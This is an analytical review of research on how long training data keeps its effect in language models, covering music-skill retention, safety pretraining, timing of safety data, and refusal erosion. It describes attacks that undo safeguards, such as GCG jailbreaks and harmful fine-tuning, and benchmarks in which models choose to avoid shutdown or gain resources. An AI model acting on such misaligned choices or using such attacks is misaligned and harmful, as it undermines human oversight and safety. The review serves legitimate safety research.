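Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear network that has two layers. The network learns a set of features, which here are directions in the input, each with a strength that the network has to match. There are three kinds:

- Invariant features have the same strength in all three stages.
- Inconsistent features appear in every stage, but the target data call for a different strength than the other two stages do.
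- Specialized features appear only in the target data.

The network represents the strength of a feature as the product of two weights, one from each layer. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are close to zero they grow slowly, and when both are exactly zero they never change. A network whose weights start near zero therefore learns its strongest features first, as in Springer and colleagues' theory of overtraining.

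Without early exposure, pretraining contains no trace of the specialized features and leaves them at zero. If the target data make up a fraction α of the pretraining mix, a specialized feature with strength β has an effective strength of α × β. In the formal result, the network learns this feature only if it is stronger in the mix than the inconsistent features:

α × β > (1 − α) × (inconsistent strength in web text) + α × (inconsistent strength in target data)

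Suppose the mix is 1% music, and one inconsistent feature has strength 0.02 in web text and chemistry but 1 in music. The threshold is then 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.03. Pretraining learns a specialized music feature with strength 5, whose effective strength is 0.05, but not one with strength 2, whose effective strength is 0.02. With this 1% mix, pretraining learns any specialized music feature with a strength above about 3.

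Post-training then adjusts whichever features the network already has. In this model, the music loss is the sum of the squared gaps between the learned strengths and the ones that music calls for. With a specialized feature of strength 5, the calculation gives:

| | No early exposure | 1% early exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent feature after post-training | 1 | 0 |
| Specialized feature after post-training | 0 | 5 |
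| Music loss after post-training | 25 | 1 |
| Music loss after chemistry | 25.96 | 1 |

The network without early exposure can improve at music only by changing the inconsistent feature, and the chemistry data then change it back. The network with early exposure has stored what it learned about music in the specialized feature. Chemistry inputs never activate that feature, so they produce no gradient for it, and its strength stays at 5.

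This gives a plausible reason why a small amount of early data could have a lasting effect, but it relies on strong assumptions, including that post-training cannot create a feature that is absent after pretraining. Real training, however, leaves small nonzero weights, and a long enough post-training phase could make them grow.

Another assumption is that pretraining stops after the network has learned the specialized feature but before it has learned the inconsistent one. With longer pretraining, the early-exposure network would learn both. Its music loss would then rise from 0 to 0.96 during the chemistry phase, the same increase as in the other network. It would therefore no longer forget less, though it would still end with a much lower loss.

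The theory's most important assumption for durability is that the later data never activate the specialized feature. Chemistry and music may come close to meeting this assumption. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests would violate it, because the new examples contain the same kind of request as the refusal training. The theory therefore doesn't predict that refusals would survive such fine-tuning.

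Two of the appendix's conditions also contradict each other. To pass the threshold, the specialized feature has to be stronger than the inconsistent feature is in the target data. But another condition requires the specialized feature's strength to be less than half the difference between the inconsistent feature's strengths in the target data and in web text. The example above drops this second condition. The proof uses it only to show that the network without early exposure forgets something, which follows anyway if each stage trains for long enough, so the error looks fixable.

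The model also overstates the immediate benefit of early exposure. In the example, early exposure greatly improves the music loss right after post-training, but the language models in the first experiment showed almost no difference at that point. In *Learning to Remember*, the undergraduate thesis based on this project, Feng (2026) calls the theory "a mechanistic illustration rather than a proof about modern language models".

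### Equal success on the new task

Both controlled experiments used a fixed learning rate for the chemistry stage, and the reported results cover only music loss, so some models may have kept more of their music skill because they learned less chemistry.

Feng and colleagues address this possibility in a separate set of runs. They varied the learning rate and other settings in post-training, fine-tuned each resulting model at several learning rates, and plotted the best combinations of old and new losses. They did this for four sequences, with FLAN, a collection of instruction-following examples, as the additional dataset:

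| Post-training | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Music | Chemistry |
| Music | Instructions |
| Instructions | Chemistry |
| Instructions | Music |

Early exposure improved the trade-off in all four at 135 million parameters, and the models also kept more of their performance on web text. Post-training in these runs continued until the target loss stopped improving, so total exposure was not held fixed. The study therefore has one experiment that controls for the amount of data and another that controls for success on the new task, but none that controls for both.

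Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Using it in post-training improved retention beyond the gains from early exposure at both model sizes, although at 1 billion parameters it often made the models worse on web text. Replaying web text during post-training added to the benefit in the smaller models but had little effect on this trade-off in the larger ones.

The larger models had 1.03 billion parameters and were pretrained on 20 billion tokens. Early exposure again helped when the target was music. With FLAN as the target and music as the later task, it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one, though it did help the models keep their performance on web text. When the researchers replaced FLAN with Tulu 3, a newer mixture that includes chat, mathematics, code and safety examples, early exposure did improve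 the trade-off. The effect is therefore not limited to specialist text, but the evidence for instruction following is mixed at this size.

### Familiar examples in a 7-billion-parameter model

Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo 2 7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned its SFT version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 examples from its SFT data. They used the base model's loss on each example as a stand-in for early exposure, reasoning that a low loss means the content was already familiar.

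Among examples on which the SFT model did equally well, familiar ones showed about a quarter as much forgetting as unfamiliar ones. Familiar examples also showed less forgetting within individual sources of SFT data, so differences between sources do not explain the pattern.

This comparison has a weakness that the pretraining experiments with a fixed budget do not share. If two examples have the same loss after SFT but one had a much higher loss before it, SFT taught the model more about that one, so there is more to forget. Suppose SFT lowered the loss on a familiar example from 1.2 to 1.0 and on an unfamiliar one from 1.8 to 1.0. If chemistry training undid a tenth of each gain, the losses would rise by 0.02 and 0.08, a fourfold difference. Some examples may also be familiar because they consist of common phrases, which the chemistry text would keep reinforcing. The result is compatible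 with a benefit from early exposure but is weak evidence for it.

### The Finetuner's Fallacy

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (DatologyAI, 2026), a related study at larger budgets, argues that developers should mix specialist data into pretraining instead of saving all of it for fine-tuning. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, with 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the mix coming from a specialist dataset. The three specialist datasets covered music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, and each had about 300 million tokens. A 2% mix amounts to 4 billion specialist tokens, or about 13 passes through one dataset. They then fine-tuned each model on the same specialist dataset and compared it with a model that had trained on specialist data only in fine-tuning.

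| Domain | Reduction in domain loss | Pretraining tokens the standard model needs to match | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times as many | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times as many | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times as many | 23% |

The reductions in loss are small, but for proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model did better than a standard model with three times as many parameters. With a 2% mix, accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and up to 4 on a music theory test.

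Early exposure helped most when the general text contained little that resembled the target. In a translation experiment with 160-million-parameter models, the gain grew from about 2% to about 5% as the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%. This fits the idea of specialized features, since a model that already knows the domain from general text has less need of a special mix. Models with early exposure also lost less general ability during fine-tuning, probably because they started closer to the target and needed smaller changes.

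DatologyAI did not test how long the specialist skill lasts. Fine-tuning on the specialist data was the last stage, so the study measured loss on the specialist domain right after that training, and the forgetting it reports is of general text. The study also did not hold exposure fixed, because a model with early exposure trained on the specialist data many more times. The researchers tuned the number of fine-tuning passes for the standard model, so repeating the data more often at the end would not have closed the gap.

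Repetition also limits how much early data is useful. For pretraining runs under 30 billion tokens, mixing in 10% music data gave the lowest music loss. By 50 billion tokens, models trained on that mix had begun to overfit, and beyond 240 billion the best share was 2%. With a music set of only 30 million tokens, a 1% mix confined to the last 20 billion tokens of a 200-billion-token run worked better than mixing the data in from the start. It beat even a 0.1% mix throughout the run, which contained the same 200 million music tokens, so with equal exposure in pretraining, seeing the data later gave a better immediate result.

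That result does not contradict the fixed-budget experiment, in which saving the music text for last also gave the best immediate loss.

### Size of the phase and share of the data

The fixed-budget experiment is direct evidence that data volume doesn't fully explain retention. The music text made up 2.9% of the data in every run with the largest set, but retention changed depending on where the text was placed. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 0.25 moves 75 million tokens, about 0.7% of the total, without adding any.

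The recency account explains the immediate loss better, since models did best at music when they had trained on it last. But recent training did not make the skill last. Retention improved with early data, which fits a weak form of the primacy account in which "early" means before post-training. The experiment does not test whether the start of pretraining is better than the end.

Compute share still predicts the direction of this result. The effect of the same music tokens lasted longer when they were part of a phase that used about 97% of the compute than when they were in a separate phase that used 3%. However, nearly all the compute in the larger phase went to web text. If the phase's size matters, it may be because a larger phase provides more general text to mix with the music, or more time to form separate features. The linear model supports the second explanation, and under its assumptions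 a small mix is enough once it passes the threshold.

A direct test would mix the same 300 million music tokens into pretraining runs of different lengths, then apply the same post-training and chemistry training. If retention improved with length, the size of the surrounding phase would matter even with the amount of music fixed. But longer runs would also dilute the music and, as the overtraining experiments found, make the weights more fragile, so retention could improve or worsen. The existing models were pretrained on about 74 tokens per parameter at the smaller size and 20 at the larger, far below the 2,500 at which overtraining began to harm OLMo-1B.

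Feng and colleagues measured loss because models this small score close to chance on many tasks. But average loss on music or instruction data can improve without any change in whether a model refuses a dangerous request. The target training and the later training were also ordinary next-token or supervised training. No stage used preference optimization or reinforcement learning, so the result does not yet extend to the methods developers use to shape much of an assistant's behavior.

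## Does safety data last best when added at the start, middle or end of pretraining?

Developers can also mix safety data into pretraining, and recent studies have compared different times for adding it. These studies use models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measure behavior, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests, whereas the music experiments measured loss. Their results differ on the best time to start, but most of the studies change the amount of safety data along with its timing, so the differences are not all due to timing.

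### Safety data in pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. Their final model, SafeLM, combines four changes to that text:

- A language model rewrote moderately harmful text (scores 1 to 3) to explain its context and risks.
- It turned the most harmful text (scores 4 and 5) into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why.
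- It rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about why the behavior is wrong.
- The researchers inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages, filling about 5% of the positions.

The tags matter mainly for decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Ordinary top-k decoding picks each token at random from the k most likely ones. Maini and colleagues designed SafeBeam for tagged models. It keeps several candidate continuations and at each step discards the half most likely to produce the warning tag next.

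All the models then went through the same kind of instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Afterwards, they complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and measured the attack success rate again.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
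| Score-0 text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Before instruction tuning, the attack success rate was 11% with safety data in pretraining and 44% without it. Instruction tuning hid that gap, and math fine-tuning brought it back. But the safer models had also trained on far more safety data in total, so the table does not show that the effects of safety data last longer when it is added in pretraining than when the same data is added later.

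Maini and colleagues used the tags to compare pretraining and instruction tuning more directly. Attack success after math fine-tuning was about 8% when the model had learned the tags in pretraining and about 30% when it had learned them only in instruction tuning. But pretraining contains far more tagged text than instruction tuning. The 8% figure also matches the result for the full recipe, which includes rewritten text and refusals, while the other model had standard pretraining, so those additions may account for some of the gap.

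### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested timing with the same datasets and model size. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the safety data from the start, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%, and the last two trained only on safe text until then. A fourth trained on safe text throughout. The researchers ran the experiment with all the interventions and again without the tags.

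After the same instruction tuning, each model trained for one pass through the GSM8K math problems. Afterward, with ordinary decoding, the safest model was the one whose safety data began about 20% of the way through pretraining. With SafeBeam, the safest was the one that had safety data from the start.

For ordinary decoding, the paper plots the attack rates without listing them, and it gives the best starting point as roughly 20% in one place, "0% or 20%" in a caption, and 20% or 60% in its summary of the results. The error bands come from sampling each model five times, so they do not measure how much results would vary between pretraining runs. It is safer to conclude that a short delay did no harm, and may have helped, than that 20% is the best starting point.

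An earlier start also means more safety data. The training mixture included safety data for 600 billion tokens with a start at 0%, 480 billion at 20%, and 240 billion at 60%. If only the amount mattered, the model with the earliest start should have been the safest under both decoding methods. Sam and colleagues acknowledge the confound but point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. They suggest that a model may need to learn general language first so that it can connect safety lessons to concepts it already has, but they did not test this explanation.

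The tagged data could also explain why an early start helped more with SafeBeam, without any special effect of learning something first. These data contain harmful passages in their original form, so starting earlier gives the model more training on harmful text as well as more practice at predicting the tag. SafeBeam uses the tag to avoid such text, but ordinary decoding does not. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could best separate safe from harmful text in the model's final layer when training had included tagged data from the beginning.

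The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a request. Under SafeBeam, the models that started safety data later resisted these attacks better than the one that started at 0%. Under ordinary decoding, timing made no noticeable difference.

Later papers sometimes cite this work for a simpler conclusion. DatologyAI, for example, cites it and *Safety Pretraining* as showing that behaviors learned in pretraining are hard to remove in post-training. Sam and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and varied when safety data was introduced during pretraining. Under ordinary decoding, they did not find that starting earlier was always better.

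Their experiment also omits the best test of the primacy account, which would be to train a model on safety data only at the start and then on hundreds of billions of tokens without it. Once safety data entered the mixture, it stayed there until the end of pretraining, so the results cannot show whether what a model learns from early safety data lasts without more of it.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

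Tice and colleagues studied a different kind of safety data. They generated news articles, research papers, stories and other documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. In the main experiment, these documents made up about 1% of the tokens in pretraining and midtraining.

The models answered 4,174 two-option questions about situations such as a chance to avoid shutdown or gain resources. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model chose the misaligned option. The rates below are for the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the documents covered.

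Before post-training, the aligned documents lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered it only to 31%. After SFT and DPO, with a system prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34% for the baseline and 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. On the 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates were 31% and 7%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

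To study timing, the researchers also trained some models on the documents only in midtraining and others only in an extra phase at the end. The last columns of this table give results without a system prompt.

| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Aligned: before post-training | Aligned: after | Misaligned: before | Misaligned: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (baseline) | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
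| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Very end only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Among the models given aligned documents, the one given them at the very end had the lowest misalignment rate before post-training, but the one given them throughout had the lowest rate afterwards. Feng and colleagues found a similar crossover with a fixed amount of music text, but here the model given the documents throughout also trained on about ten times as much relevant data.

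The extra phase was even smaller than the paper suggests. Tice and colleagues describe it as the final 1% of base model training, but it had 1 billion tokens and followed 550 billion:

1 billion ÷ 551 billion ≈ 0.18%

Only half of those tokens, about 0.09% of the total, were synthetic. At 4.19 million tokens per batch, the phase took about 240 updates. Its effect nevertheless survived SFT on about 4 billion tokens, followed by DPO. After post-training, this model was only 2 percentage points worse than the one trained on the documents throughout. That gap is small compared with the variation across prompt wordings, and each model comes from a single training run.

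Which of the two models did better also depends on how the researchers tested them. With the helpful, honest and harmless system prompt, their rates were almost identical, at 9.3% and 9.4%. When text about AI was filtered out of the rest of the training data, adding the documents at the very end led to a lower rate without a system prompt (11.9% against 15.6%) but a higher rate with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt (12.4% against 7.3%).

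The two models that got 500 million synthetic tokens provide a cleaner test of timing. They trained on the same documents, one during midtraining and the other during the final phase, and both phases raised the learning rate to 0.000225 and then lowered it to zero along the same curve. The model that got the documents later was more aligned both before and after post-training. This favors adding the documents later, but they also made up half of the final phase and only about 1% of midtraining. A batch that is half synthetic pushes the weights much more consistently in one direction.

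Another measure of durability is the share of each model's advantage over the baseline that survived post-training. The model with documents throughout began 35.5 points below the baseline and ended 21.7 points below it, so it kept 61% of its advantage. The model with documents at the very end kept 45%, and the model with documents only in midtraining kept 28%. These percentages are approximate because the prompts used before post-training told the model that it was an AI, while those used afterwards did not. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the prompts match more closely and the percentages rise to 81%, 61% and 54%, respectively. By this measure, the effect was most durable when documents were added throughout, but either the longer exposure or the larger amount of data could be responsible.

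The content of the documents mattered as well as their number. During midtraining, Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include well-behaved AI characters. The fiction reduced misalignment much less than the documents about specific high-stakes choices did. The high-stakes documents also lowered scores for some undesirable personality traits, but this effect was less durable, and post-training removed most of those differences between models.

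### When bad examples make a model easier to correct

The model trained on misaligned documents throughout was worse than the baseline before post-training, at 51% against 45%, but better afterwards, at 27% against 35%. If durability depended on the volume of data, training on 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI systems should have made the misbehavior harder to remove. Yet the models trained on only 500 million such tokens, late in training, remained worse than the baseline after post-training.

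Some of the change happened before post-training. The model's misalignment rate fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this drop. For the change during post-training, they point to earlier work in which exposure to bad text made a model easier to correct.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of each model's output from 0 to 100.

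| Share of 4chan text | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

On prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups, DPO lowered toxicity by 22 points in the model trained partly on 4chan data and by 2.5 points in the model trained only on clean data. On another set of prompts, the reductions were 33 and 1.5 points. The benefit leveled off or reversed when 4chan made up more than 10% to 15% of the training data.

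Li, Chen and colleagues think the toxic text helps a model represent toxicity separately from other concepts. They define the entanglement of a feature as

entanglement = largest |cosine| between the feature's direction and any other feature's direction

A value of 0 means the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, so training could suppress it without affecting them, while a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another feature. In a toy network with more features than dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the data rose. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately in the internal activations of the language models trained on 4chan.

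This experiment is stronger evidence against the volume account than the one with misaligned documents, because the researchers kept the amount of clean text fixed and trained each model with two random seeds. More training on a behavior made it stronger at first but also easier to remove. The experiment does not show whether the correction lasts, because training ended with DPO.

### Content a model never learned

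These results may also explain why Maini and colleagues' model trained only on safe text did worse than the one trained on raw web text. A model trained without any harmful content may have trouble recognizing a harmful request. But filtering can work very well when the aim is to keep specific knowledge out of a model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) removed text about a hazardous scientific subject from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on text about the subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Earlier methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

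Knowledge that a model never learned therefore stayed absent much longer than knowledge that later training had suppressed. A suppressed fact may still be in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to remove whatever hides it, whereas a fact the model never learned has to come from the new data. This kind of durability differs from that of a refusal habit, which training has to install and then maintain. The models still did well on questions when the prompt included the relevant text.

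The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the models' original training. The resistance is large compared with that of other safeguards, but it does not show that filtering would withstand a determined effort with more data.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Specific scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, and a model cannot easily guess them. A tendency to comply requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from ordinary text in which people answer questions. This hypothesis is based on comparing studies, since O'Brien and colleagues did not filter for both knowledge and propensities in the same experiment.

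*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) tested one limit of filtering in an invented world of compounds and their effects. Its small models could reconstruct harmful answers from harmless statements, because a fact about what a compound does also helps answer which compound has that effect. When only the explicitly harmful statements were removed, attacks still succeeded 43% of the time after benign fine-tuning. Removing everything about harmful effects brought that rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. Filtering therefore reliably keeps content out of a model only if the model cannot infer it from the remaining data.

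### How later training changes the result

In their benign test, Tice and colleagues trained their finished models further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and code. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels, whichever documents the model had trained on earlier. Post-training had lowered the baseline's rate from 45% to 35%, and the rate did not drift back toward 45% as elasticity would predict.

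This was a mild test, because the new training may have taught the models little they did not already do. The multiple-choice questions came from data already used in the models' midtraining and SFT, and the code came from the Olmo 3 post-training collection. The baseline was also stable, so the test does not show that alignment from pretraining lasts longer than alignment from post-training.

In Maini and colleagues' experiment, a single pass through GSM8K did far more damage, raising the attack success rate of the model with standard pretraining from near zero to 38.8%. GSM8K contains only several thousand problems, which is far less text than 728 million tokens. The amount of later training therefore does not predict erosion across these studies. The studies also differ in the behavior they measured, which was compliance with harmful requests in one and choices between two options in the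 other, and in how much the later training overlapped with earlier training.

Tice and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Such narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. All four models became broadly misaligned, including the one whose pretraining included aligned documents throughout, and none of the pretraining mixtures gave consistent protection.

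SafeLM's advantage also depended on the kind of later training. When Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM and a model with standard pretraining on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, both models' attack success rates rose above 75%. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered variants of the *Safety Pretraining* models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. These findings are compatible with the benefit that Maini and colleagues reported after training on math problems, because such training does not directly reward harmful answers.

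Li, Tang and colleagues developed a method that did better under harmful fine-tuning. They inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, and trained the model to stop after an unsafe one. A comparison model was trained to give verdicts only in SFT. Both models remained safe after benign fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning, the comparison model quickly stopped giving verdicts, while the model also trained on them in pretraining kept giving them much longer.

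However, the researchers helped both models by mixing about 30 of the original SFT examples into the later training data, a form of replay, and by beginning each response with the opening of a verdict. Without these aids, the attack success rate of the model with pretraining verdicts was 21% instead of 0% after benign fine-tuning, and 80% instead of 7% after harmful fine-tuning. The verdicts in 100 billion tokens of pretraining text were therefore not enough to preserve the behavior on their own. The model trained on verdicts in both phases also trained on far more of them than the comparison model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of learning early from the effect of more training.

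### Amount, measure and timing

Early safety data appears to have an advantage partly because the models given it trained on more safety data in total. Maini and colleagues, and Li, Tang and colleagues, compared models that had safety data in both pretraining and post-training with models that had it mainly or only in post-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found that when later SFT contained little safety data, models that had seen such data in midtraining stayed safe, while models that hadn't became less safe. The models that stayed safe had also trained on more safety data overall.

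The amount of data cannot explain everything, though. Under ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues found no steady benefit from more safety data. In the experiment on AI documents, misalignment after post-training was 24% when the model trained on 500 million tokens of them in midtraining, and 15% when it trained on the same tokens at the very end.

The two main studies of timing seem to disagree because of the choice of measure. Sam and colleagues compared how safe their models were after math training, and the result depended on the decoding method. Tice and colleagues found that documents added late had the largest effect before post-training, but documents spread throughout pretraining kept more of their effect afterwards. A developer who tested only the base model would therefore add the documents at the very end, but testing after post-training would give little reason to prefer either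 timing.

A better test would give each model the same safety documents at the same density and learning rate, in a block at the start, middle or end of pretraining. All the models would then go through identical post-training, followed by both benign and harmful fine-tuning. Neither study ran this comparison, and even the model that Tice and colleagues trained on safety documents from the start kept getting them through midtraining. So it is unknown whether the effects of safety data can last when a model trains on it only at the start.

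## Can a short phase at the end of pretraining protect what post-training installs?

A training phase can also affect durability indirectly, by changing how much of what a later phase teaches survives further training. Lu and colleagues tested this with models that differed only in the last text they trained on before SFT. SFT taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and further training then weakened the refusal.

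### Six endings to one pretraining run

Lu and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies. They trained each copy on a final 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, using a different kind of text for each: educational web pages, another web collection called DCLM, mathematical web pages, synthetic textbooks, prose about how AI models should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

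All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. After SFT they were hard to tell apart. Across three sets of harmful requests, the web-text model refused 89.5% on average and the safety-text model 88.2%. DPO then lowered refusal in both, by these numbers of percentage points:

| Test set | Erosion after web text | Erosion after safety text | Protection |
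|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web-text model therefore ended at about 57% refusal and the safety-text model at about 64%, although a test after SFT would have slightly favored the web-text model. These figures exclude test prompts that also appeared in the sources of the safety text, and they are averages over three random seeds. The seeds vary only SFT, DPO and evaluation, so they do not show how much the outcome would vary if the final window were run again.

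Some of the benefit came simply from continuing pretraining. A model that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT lost 37.8 points under DPO. Further pretraining on web text reduced that loss by 5.6 points, and safety text reduced it by another 8.2.

Protection depended on the content of the window. Neither DCLM nor mathematics gave any. The prose about model behavior contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text but had no consistent effect, so the models were probably not just memorizing those phrases. The result for the synthetic textbooks is harder to explain, because they had nothing to do with safety, yet after DPO the model trained on them refused about as often as the safety-text model (the difference was not statistically significant).

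In a check with one seed, DPO moved the weights of the web-text and safety-text models by nearly the same distance, about 0.17% of their size in each layer. How far the weights moved therefore does not explain why one model lost more refusal behavior than the other.

### Other kinds of later training

Training on arithmetic is a cleaner test of wash-out than DPO on general preference data, because the preference data may itself weaken refusal. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the web-text and safety-text models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Both models reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model. On a second arithmetic task, combining given numbers to reach a target, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. The models learned each task equally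 well, so the safety-text model's smaller losses were not due to learning less.

The result also held when human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, replaced the original preference data. That shorter DPO run lowered the refusal rate by 9.1 points in the web-text model and 6.8 in the safety-text model. In Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, DPO lowered it by 25.3 points in the web-text version (from 84.3% to 59.0%) and 10.5 in the safety-text version (from 79.6% to 69.1%), so the safety-text version ended higher despite starting lower.

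The protection also appears with a separate classifier, WildGuard, in place of stock-phrase counting. On newly generated answers to five test sets, it averaged 8.2 points with WildGuard and 9.3 with phrase counting.

More durable refusal did not clearly make the OLMo model safer. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and its average score on four capability tests was 0.9 points lower. WildGuard's ratings of how harmful the responses were differed at most weakly between the two models. The window seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse.

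### The same text in opposite orders

To separate the effect of the safety text's position from the effect of its amount, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches, each on 500 million tokens of DCLM and 500 million tokens of the safety text. One branch got the safety text last and the other got it first. Both then went through SFT and DPO as before.

| Test set | Erosion with safety text last | Erosion with safety text first |
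|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 34.8 | 50.7 |

When the safety text came first, the model lost about as much refusal on AdvBench and XSTest as the web-text model had, and more on BeaverTails. Both branches used the same compute on the same data, so neither compute share nor data share explains the gap. This is among the clearest results supporting the recency account.

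The protection itself is also fragile, since 500 million tokens of ordinary web text removed it. SFT came after the safety text too but did not remove the protection. One reason may be the learning rate, which was about four times higher in the final windows than in SFT and about 150 times higher than in DPO. SFT also included safety examples, which could have reinforced what the safety text taught. Avoiding a long stretch of unrelated training at a high learning rate after the safety text may matter more than putting that text last.

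In the music experiments of Feng and colleagues, moving data from post-training into pretraining made a skill last longer, which seems to conflict with this result. But they spread the early data through pretraining up to its end, so no block of pure web text came after it. They also measured how well the skill taught by that data survived, whereas Lu and colleagues measured refusal that SFT installed afterward.

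### The window as a share of earlier training

If the strength of the protection depended only on the amount of safety text, 500 million tokens should work equally well no matter when pretraining stops. Lu and colleagues tested this by starting from later checkpoints of the same model. They also tried a shorter window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. The protection figures below are averages that include the overlapping test prompts, so the first figure is slightly higher than the one given earlier.

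| Tokens in final window | Tokens before it | Window as share of earlier training | Average protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 500 million | 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 500 million | 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |
| 50 million | 49 billion | 0.102% | Clearly positive |
| 5 million | 49 billion | 0.010% | Near zero |

The number of tokens in the window is not enough to predict the effect, because the same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection at one checkpoint and almost none at another. The window's size as a share of earlier training predicts it better. When that share was about 0.01%, the effect was near zero whether the window held 5 million tokens or 500 million.

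But the two near-zero results can have different causes. Five million tokens may be too few to teach the model much. At 4 trillion tokens, there was less erosion to prevent. The web-text model there still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests after DPO, so it could have lost at most 0.3 points on that test. Its final scores on all three tests show that it lost at most about 15 points on average, compared with 32 for the early web-text model. The smaller erosion doesn't fully explain the missing protection, because the safety-text model could still have scored higher than the web-text model on BeaverTails and XSTest. Instead, it scored 1 point lower on BeaverTails and 4 points lower on XSTest.

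The 3.0-point figure is too noisy for the pair of results at 0.1% to settle the matter. Its standard deviation across seeds is 4.5 points, so it is compatible with no effect or with a large one. The later checkpoints also differ from the early one in more than token count. A model that has read 4 trillion tokens probably already knows more about harmful requests, so another 500 million tokens may add little.

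Protection also does not rise in proportion to share. The safety collection contained only 219 million distinct tokens, which the main experiment repeated about 2.3 times. A single pass, equal to 0.45% of earlier training, gave nearly the same result. Erosion on XSTest was 35.3 points after one pass and 35.7 after the full window, compared with 51.2 after web text.

If relative share matters, the method would take a lot of compute at full scale. One percent of 4 trillion tokens is 40 billion, which would take more than 180 passes through this collection. But there is no reason to treat 0.01% or 0.1% as a general threshold. The AI documents that Tice and colleagues added at the very end also made up only about 0.1% of training, and they had a visible effect after SFT and DPO.

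### Model Spec Midtraining

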